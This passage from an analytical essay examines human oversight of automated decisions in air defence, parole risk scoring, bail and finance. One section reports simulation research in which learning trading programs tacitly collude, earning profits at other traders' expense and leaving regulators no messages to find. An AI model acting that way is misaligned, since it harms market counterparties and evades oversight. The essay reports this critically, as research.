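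In the other study, people faced life-and-death choices about where to send a drone. They either decided with advice or supervised someone else's decision. They rated an AI as more capable than a human expert but less morally responsible. Their trust did not seem to depend on whether they were deciding or supervising, so giving people a veto may not make them more sceptical.

### The case for delegation and the case against

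Speed is the best argument for delegation. Hawley criticizes Patriot but still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. In this case the targets are missiles, and failing to fire can kill many people.

Machines can also keep soldiers out of danger. Christen and colleagues point out that bomb-disposal robots saved American soldiers' lives in Iraq and Afghanistan. But a soldier can operate such a robot from a distance, so this benefit doesn't always require the machine to make decisions. The machine's ability to decide matters more when the enemy can jam the link between soldier and robot.

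The argument from precision is weaker. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel's military said Gospel, its system for finding targets, helped reduce civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven. Ben Daniel adds that precision can encourage an army to attack more often. If a system halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army triples its strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. Each decision could then look better controlled even though the war did more harm overall.

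Opponents of autonomous weapons, including Sparrow, also argue that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. This objection applies to lists of people to kill, but largely not to air defence against missiles, as long as the targets really are missiles.

### Letting AI check the human

Normally an AI makes a decision and a human operator can veto it. Christen and colleagues suggest reversing these roles. In their example, a drone is carrying a bomb towards a stadium, and people on the ground may die wherever the defenders bring it down. The AI supplies information, the operator chooses the crash site, and the AI then objects if it detects that the operator is stressed or has made a clear mistake.

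Giving the AI a veto over a human operator's decision would keep the decision with someone who can be responsible for it, and the operator would form a view before hearing the AI's. Christen and colleagues say that the AI would first have to be at least as good as people at predicting human errors. Armies would also need rules for when a person may override the veto.

In the paper's own example, the AI rates a nearly empty park as the best site, but it has no information about a kindergarten party being held there. The risk is that an operator who noticed the children and chose another site might give in when the AI objected.

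An AI veto could have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the computer had correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing and could have warned the crew. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a second program using the same radar track and the same lack of an IFF response would have reached the same result as the first. An enemy might also learn how to trigger the veto.

### Rules in December 2026

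US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Air-defence systems have long had to be under "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody clearly defined this and that developers treated it as little more than having someone at the console. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in use, so the Pentagon should certify systems before awarding contracts.

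Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on a treaty. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block one.

Companies can also limit military use of their models. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed with the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not want its models used in them, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. A supplier's refusal can prevent a particular use, but the military may be able to buy a similar model elsewhere.

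The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A written promise that humans will be "involved" would still allow a check that lasts only 20 seconds.

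### The six questions

Air defence and target lists give different answers to most of the six questions.

| Question | Air defence | Lists of human targets |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there to intervene? | About a minute in the Tornado case | Often hours, but the army decides how much of it officers use |
| Do errors come to light? | Quickly, if the victim is a friendly aircraft | Often not, if nobody investigates who the dead were |
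| Can the decision be undone? | Operators can sometimes abort an interceptor in flight | Only before the strike |
| Does an adversary exploit the system? | Yes, with decoys, jamming or many missiles at once | Yes, for example by swapping phones |
| Can the affected person contest it? | A pilot can answer an IFF query, if the equipment works | No, because people don't know that they are on the list |
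| Can trials be run? | Only in tests and exercises | Only on past or invented cases |

Armies can still learn a lot from tests. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in trials of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. An army could include friendly aircraft with broken IFF in its exercises and count how often crews hold their fire and how many real missiles they let through by hesitating. It could also plant errors in target lists by adding the files of known civilians.

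## Prisons, sentencing and parole

When a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. This makes it hard to tell whether a risk score, or an official who overrules it, got the decision right. An army can test its target selection by planting a known civilian's file in a target list, because it already knows the right answer, but a parole board can't test its decisions to keep people in prison this way.

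### How a risk score works

Designers take the records of people whom the authorities released in the past and look for facts that distinguish those who reoffended from those who did not. Most tools use fairly old statistical methods instead of machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. A common method is logistic regression, which estimates a probability *p* from facts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

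ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, and each *b* is a weight estimated from the past cases. Suppose one missed court date doubles the odds of missing another. A defendant who would otherwise have a 20% chance of missing court, or odds of 1 to 4, then has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Designers often convert the weights into whole-number points that an official can add up.

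Officials use these scores at several stages. Before a trial, judges deciding on bail use a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. At sentencing, a score can identify low-risk people for an alternative to prison. Virginia introduced a tool for this in 2003. Prison staff use scores to decide where prisoners live and who may leave for a few days, and parole boards use them to decide on early release.

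The predictions are only moderately accurate. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American bail tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so even the best result put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

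The choice of past cases also affects risk estimates. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table from 1993 that most of Spain still uses. The table's designers studied nearly 1,500 inmates, of whom a third had never had temporary release, a third had returned on time and a third had absconded. Half of those released had therefore absconded, presumably far more than normal. The sample can still show which facts are associated with absconding, but a probability calculated from it would be much too high unless the designers corrected for the high share of absconders.

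### From a probability to a decision

Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a risk becomes too high. The table applies two possible thresholds to five invented prisoners.

| Prisoner | Chance of reoffending | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 66, one old conviction | 8% | Release | Release |
| Aged 45, two convictions | 19% | Release | Release |
| Aged 44, two convictions | 21% | Keep in prison | Release |
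| Aged 33, four convictions | 38% | Keep in prison | Release |
| Aged 22, six convictions | 55% | Keep in prison | Keep in prison |

With the threshold at 20%, two almost identical people get opposite decisions. Raising it to 40% frees two more prisoners, although nobody's predicted risk has changed. If there were 100 prisoners like each of those two and the predictions were right on average, the higher threshold would free 200 more people, of whom 59 would reoffend and 141 would not. Statistics can't determine whether freeing the 141 justifies the 59 reoffending, so whoever sets the threshold has much of the control over the results.

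Designers also have to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose 40% of one group reoffends and 20% of another. In both groups, a tool flags 75% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It will flag 33% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended, but 12.5% of those in the second. When groups have different rates of reoffending, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these figures. The rates may also be misleading, because they come from records of arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where the police look.

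### Louisiana: the score as a gate

Louisiana's prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed a score called TIGER about a decade ago to identify prisoners who needed counselling, drug treatment or job training. From 2018 the parole board considered it alongside other evidence. A 2024 law then made a low rating a condition of getting a hearing, ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some would not be eligible for parole anyway. Another law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1, 2024, so the rating requirement mainly affects people who were already in prison.

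Most of TIGER's factors come from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes and learned a trade in prison. The state cancelled his hearing because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, the warden praised Allen's efforts, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

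Allen's success doesn't prove the score was wrong, because many people at moderate risk never reoffend. But the board could weigh evidence that TIGER leaves out, and under the new law it would never have heard his case. A low rating can also help a prisoner. LSU partly credits TIGER for the release of a man who had spent 44 years in Angola prison.

In a later analysis, ProPublica counted 858 people paroled in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole at its earlier rate, it would have paroled about 343 people at those 714 hearings. Roughly three-quarters of the fall in paroles therefore came from fewer hearings and the rest from a lower rate of granting parole.

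TIGER accounts for only part of this. The law also requires a unanimous vote and three years of good conduct instead of one. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director says a 2017 reform had already released many nonviolent prisoners, which left harder cases.

### Catalonia: the score as advice

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi for about 15 years. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview inmates every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. The program rates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm, as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" decide whether each rating fits the person. Inmates can be released despite a high rating or refused release despite a low one.

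A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the program at least 95% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether this is because the program is usually right, because validators defer to it, or because their colleagues' judgements already shape its inputs.

In a 2014 report, RisCanvi had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, and about 82% of the people it rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 109 in every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The program would have rated 84 of them medium or high risk, along with 383 of the 891 who did not reoffend. The ratings still help distinguish levels of risk, because about 18% of people rated medium or high risk reoffended, compared with 5% of those rated low risk.

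These figures seem to come from only 410 prisoners, all of whom had received temporary release, according to Eticas Foundation. They also predate later versions of the tool. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied it, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If that is right, more overrides could mean fewer releases. Staff may also find it hard to know when to disagree with the tool. Euronews (2024) reports that an audit found the calculations "opaque" and front-line staff confused about how the system determined the final risk.

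| Part of control | Louisiana | Catalonia |
|---|---|---|
| Results match someone's goals | The legislature chose to admit only low-risk prisoners to hearings | The justice department sets the limits between risk levels |
| Errors are caught | The board cannot correct a rating that blocks a hearing, because it never hears the case | Validators can correct a rating but rarely do |
| A person can take over | The board decides, but only for prisoners with a low rating | Staff can override any rating |
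| The delegation can be withdrawn | The legislature can repeal the law, or a court can strike it down | The justice department can stop using the tool |

The law, rather than any improvement in the software, took away the board's power to hear the cases of people TIGER blocks by mistake. A more accurate TIGER would make fewer of these mistakes, but the board still couldn't hear the cases that remained.

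### Scores inside prisons

In 2024 Catalonia also began using RisCanvi to identify high-risk inmates as part of a new programme against extreme violence in prison, according to EuroPris. However, Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either never assessed them or let the assessment expire after six months. The government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but better predictions can't help with prisoners who have no valid assessment.

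British prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI, the Prison Reform Trust describes it as mainly a way to structure professional judgement, although it also generates several predictive scores. Unlike most of TIGER's factors, some of those in OASys can change, so a prisoner's progress can affect the result.

### How Kentucky's judges drifted back

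In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects using more than a million criminal cases. Releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson concluded that judges had gone back to their old habits.

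The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that even early on, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the median judge overruled them for about two-thirds of these defendants. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased as more defendants were released, and the study can't show which individual overrides were mistakes.

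Judges may care about blame as well as risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases where Kentucky judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows official advice is less likely to be blamed if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

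Kentucky also tried taking some decisions away from judges by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and increased missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Whether this is a better result depends on how one weighs time in jail against missed court dates.

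### What nobody observes

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a crime. Releasing all 100 could have led to anywhere from 12 such failures, if the other 40 all behaved well, to 52, if none of them did. The records can't show what the number would have been, because those 40 were never released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Parole boards' selection of whom to release also distorts simple comparisons. In Louisiana, 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. Parole supervision may have helped, but the board also presumably chose safer people to release.

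Researchers cannot observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They can partly get around this problem when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, because each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. More lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so researchers can see how those defendants behave.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
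|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 14% |
| Moderate | 80% | 16% |
| Lenient | 90% | 18% |

Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20% for the whole group. This estimate is reliable only if the trend continues past the most lenient judge.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this approach to 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. A tool scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

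A strict judge's defendants will commit less misconduct than a lenient judge's because fewer of them are released. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that group with the 85% who had the lowest risk scores, so any difference in misconduct comes from who was released, not how many.

The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 90% figure depends heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on assumptions about the people the judges detained.

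The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, but they used different information to do so. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources. So human judgement can help when a person knows a relevant fact that the score leaves out. But a court could not easily reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

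### The randomised study in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores nine factors covering age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signature, which requires no deposit. For two and a half years, judges saw the PSA in a random half of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial.

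| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA made judges agree with it slightly more often, but they required cash bail about as often as before. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judges' decisions.

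Random assignment made this comparison possible despite the missing outcomes, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If judges who saw the PSA released three fewer of these people per hundred, they must have required cash bail from three more. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

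The PSA's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same problem with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, so human judgement seems to have made the decisions less harsh.

This appears to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a score, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with the threshold built into its recommendations, which was stricter than the judges were. A tool can rank people well and still give bad advice if its threshold is wrong. The two places also used different tools, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference.

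Dane County ended randomization before hearing the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 2020 judges would see the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no evidence that judges rely on them too much. This differs from the automation bias found in many medical experiments, and perhaps from the experience in Catalonia. Judges may feel more entitled to disagree with a score because the law gives them the decision and the score adds little to what they already know.

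### Whose control

Louisiana's law moved control from the parole board to the legislature. The board's director said the reforms "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana", and voters who wanted fewer releases got them. A former board member disagreed, asking, "Why have a parole board?" Prisoners lost the most control, because good behavior can't improve a rating that depends on their past.

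A risk score could give prisoners more control than a parole board does. If the score used factors they could change and its weights were public, prisoners would know what to work on, whereas a board can turn someone down for reasons nobody could have predicted. RisCanvi's regular reviews allow for change, but prisoners can't easily plan around the tool because it is opaque.

Citizens may also feel they have lost control when a government delegates decisions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with a survey experiment about AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency increased trust but reduced people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that decisions were hard to understand, challenge or reverse. This resembles Di Nucci's control paradox,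 but the experiment measured feelings about imagined cases. Few citizens imagine themselves as the prisoner, and they might feel in control of a parole board even if its decisions were no better than random.

### Time, appeals and trials

Officials have more time to decide than a missile crew, though sometimes not much. Bail hearings in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied usually last less than five minutes, and judges generally decide beforehand from a written report. Parole boards can take far longer.

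Officials hear about crimes by people they released but not about unnecessary detentions, so they will probably become stricter. A court can take a released person back into custody, but nobody can undo the crime or give back years spent in prison. Prisoners might try to manipulate a score by giving false answers in interviews, but they can't change their age at first arrest, and they have far fewer ways to deceive the system than an enemy army does.

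Contesting a score is difficult. AlgorithmWatch reports that Catalan judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, which leaves little room to appeal against RisCanvi itself. The EU court's later ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores suggests prisoners could argue that the score is effectively the decision, because staff almost always follow it. However, that ruling may not apply, because separate EU rules cover data used in carrying out criminal penalties. In Louisiana, some legal scholars think the parole law may be unconstitutional because it makes existing sentences harsher, but a case on that ground would challenge the law rather than an individual prisoner's rating.

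Dane County showed that trials are possible. Louisiana could give hearings to a random sample of otherwise eligible prisoners with a moderate rating and let the board decide as it used to. The later records of those released would show how often people whose TIGER ratings now bar them from a hearing reoffend, at least among those the board considers safe.

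## Finance

In lending, a person has time to review each case, so what matters is whether the review improves the decision. Banks, like parole boards, seldom learn whether their refusals were mistakes. In fast trading, nobody can review each order, so people have to exercise most of their control before trading starts. A trading firm usually discovers its mistakes within minutes, but it can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in that time.

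### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a simple automated system, split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the router's failure back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
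2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
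5. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.
6. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept running. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

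The router made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one, but staff could have disconnected it at any time. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. They tried to repair the router instead, which required a correct diagnosis, and they misdiagnosed the problem.

Senior staff at Knight saw unwanted positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit didn't block any orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged behind the trading. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router within about a second.

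Power Peg was old code that followed its instructions, so the case is evidence about speed and neglect rather than growing intelligence. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These futures track the S&P 500 share index. The official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), describes a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

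This rule works if high volume means that many investors want to buy. But that afternoon, high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If such trading doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would double its sales from 9,000 to 18,000, although no new investor wanted to buy.

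The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

No owner wanted the crash, even though each program did roughly what its owner wanted. Most owners could not have prevented it by supervising their own programs more closely, though the fund company perhaps could have. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time.

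Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders did not cause the 2010 flash crash but made it worse, because they took the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed orders he intended to cancel. Other researchers doubt that these orders could have caused the crash.

### Limits set in advance

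Firms and exchanges use three main controls that people set before anything goes wrong.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order that is too large or badly priced before it reaches the exchange | Many small orders can add up to a large one, unless the limit counts them together |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading after a sharp price move | The first move has already happened |
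| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | The firm keeps whatever it has already bought or sold |

The SEC has required pre-trade limits since 2011. A broker's systems must block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and the broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year. Knight Capital paid $12 million in the first case under this rule (SEC, 2013).

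During the flash crash, a circuit breaker in the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, which give traders time to return to the market together. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short for a fall caused by major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

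A kill switch would have saved Knight a great deal of money, but it can also create risk. If someone stops a firm's program after it has bought shares but before it has sold the matching futures, the firm may be badly exposed to a fall in prices.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of shares worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

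The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the basket's true value. But a price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed the mistyped number with a minus sign, −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, so the check did not reveal the error.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked to override all the "soft" warnings. Hard blocks, which traders can't override, removed some of the orders. A second box showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

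| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Left after the first hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Still available to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. After about 11 minutes, a separate risk system showed a rapidly growing position that made no sense, and the trader cancelled the order three minutes later. By then, Citigroup had sold 24 times as much as intended, a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4%, and the bank had lost $48 million.

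The other human checks failed. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed the task to another desk because staff were on leave. The covering desk didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and was searching news services to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

In this case the person overruled a machine that was right. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. But limits set in advance also need review. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price move at which a control suspends trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and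 the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, Britain's banking regulator, added £33.9 million.

### Programs that learn to collude

Programs that learn from their own profits can find strategies that nobody asked for. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market where programs with private information about an asset learned to trade by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they made larger profits than traders would make if they competed.

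In an invented example, two trading programs know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares, so buying fewer shares can earn them more.

| Strategy | Shares each program buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| Hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |

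If one program holds back, the other can make about $14,060 by buying 3,750 shares. Dou and colleagues found two ways programs stayed cautious anyway. When prices contained little random noise, programs learned to hold back until an unusual price suggested that a rival had not, and then to trade aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When prices were noisy, programs sometimes lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck and stopped trying them. Because they all shared this flaw in how they learned, they all stayed cautious.

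The programs' owners get the higher profits they want, at the expense of everyone they trade with. Prices also reflect less of the information the programs have. An owner could still switch a program off but has no reason to, and a regulator looking for an agreement would find no messages. These results come from simulations, so they don't show how common such behavior is in real markets, where rivals and conditions keep changing.

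The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make crises more likely. It also warned that if many firms used models with the same weakness, they could misjudge the same risk at the same time. In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, focused on reliance on a few AI suppliers and found that authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage.

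A shared supplier makes it harder for banks to take back decisions they have delegated. A bank can drop one model, but its replacement may run on the same cloud service or make the same errors. If several banks have to switch at once, the alternative supplier may not have enough capacity for them all. AI agents that trade on their own would add the risk of a flash crash, because many of them could react to the same news in the same way within seconds.

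### Machines against underwriters

People have time to make lending decisions themselves, so researchers can compare their decisions with a machine's. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car lender that randomly sent each application to a machine or a human underwriter. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The machine and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

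In an earlier presentation, Jansen and colleagues (2021) reported that the experiment covered about 2 million applications and led to 140,000 loans. Part of the machine's advantage came from loans just below 125% of the car's value, the level above which the lender restricted risky borrowers. Human underwriters approved more high-risk borrowers just under this limit and offered them lower interest rates, probably to win business from car dealers. Automation therefore gave the lender more control over its staff. Borrowers may see it differently, because the machine set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

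Automated lending may lose its advantage after a shock. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders tended to switch between human and automated decisions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, both kinds of loan performed about equally well. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often, apparently because the models relied on data from normal times, while human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it compared borrowers with fairly high credit scores.

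Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved more applications to people during the pandemic, but only modestly, because they had too few underwriters and couldn't quickly hire more. Their staff still had the skill to take over, whereas a lender that had dismissed its underwriters would have lacked that skill as well as the capacity.

### Letting loan officers adjust the model

Other experiments kept the machine's recommendation and varied how much people could change it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that sold goods on credit and used a neural network to decide how much credit to give each customer. A randomly chosen half of the companies got a slider to adjust the recommended amount.

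The slider improved results overall, but it reduced credit risk only among customers the model had little information about, namely private firms with no public accounts or social media. Where suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained more sales. The model had learned only to predict late payment. A supplier might accept more late payment in return for more business, so some apparent mistakes could have served the supplier's goals.

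People can also improve a loan model's decisions by correcting the right cases. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it helped them notice when those reasons contradicted each other. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports another experiment, at an Asian microloan company. People there reduced defaults below the machine's level when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, but explanations alone didn't help.

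Results may be less favourable in ordinary practice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese lender that had let AI decide alone, then brought back loan officers because the AI was refusing too many small businesses. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent, although slightly more than half of their decisions increased it. Officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help. They did worse when they knew the borrower, were tired or were trying to meet a weekly target. These patterns are correlations, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned.

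*Second Opinions* found more value in human review at the American lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for verification. Reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes helped predict who would default, even among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles.

A machine's score can make people work harder, although Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when their AI was more accurate. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly introduced credit scores to the loan committees of a bank that lent to small businesses. Lending became more profitable, and committees passed fewer decisions up to managers. Members also worked harder when they only expected to receive a score, perhaps because it would expose careless work.

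### Money, records and reversibility

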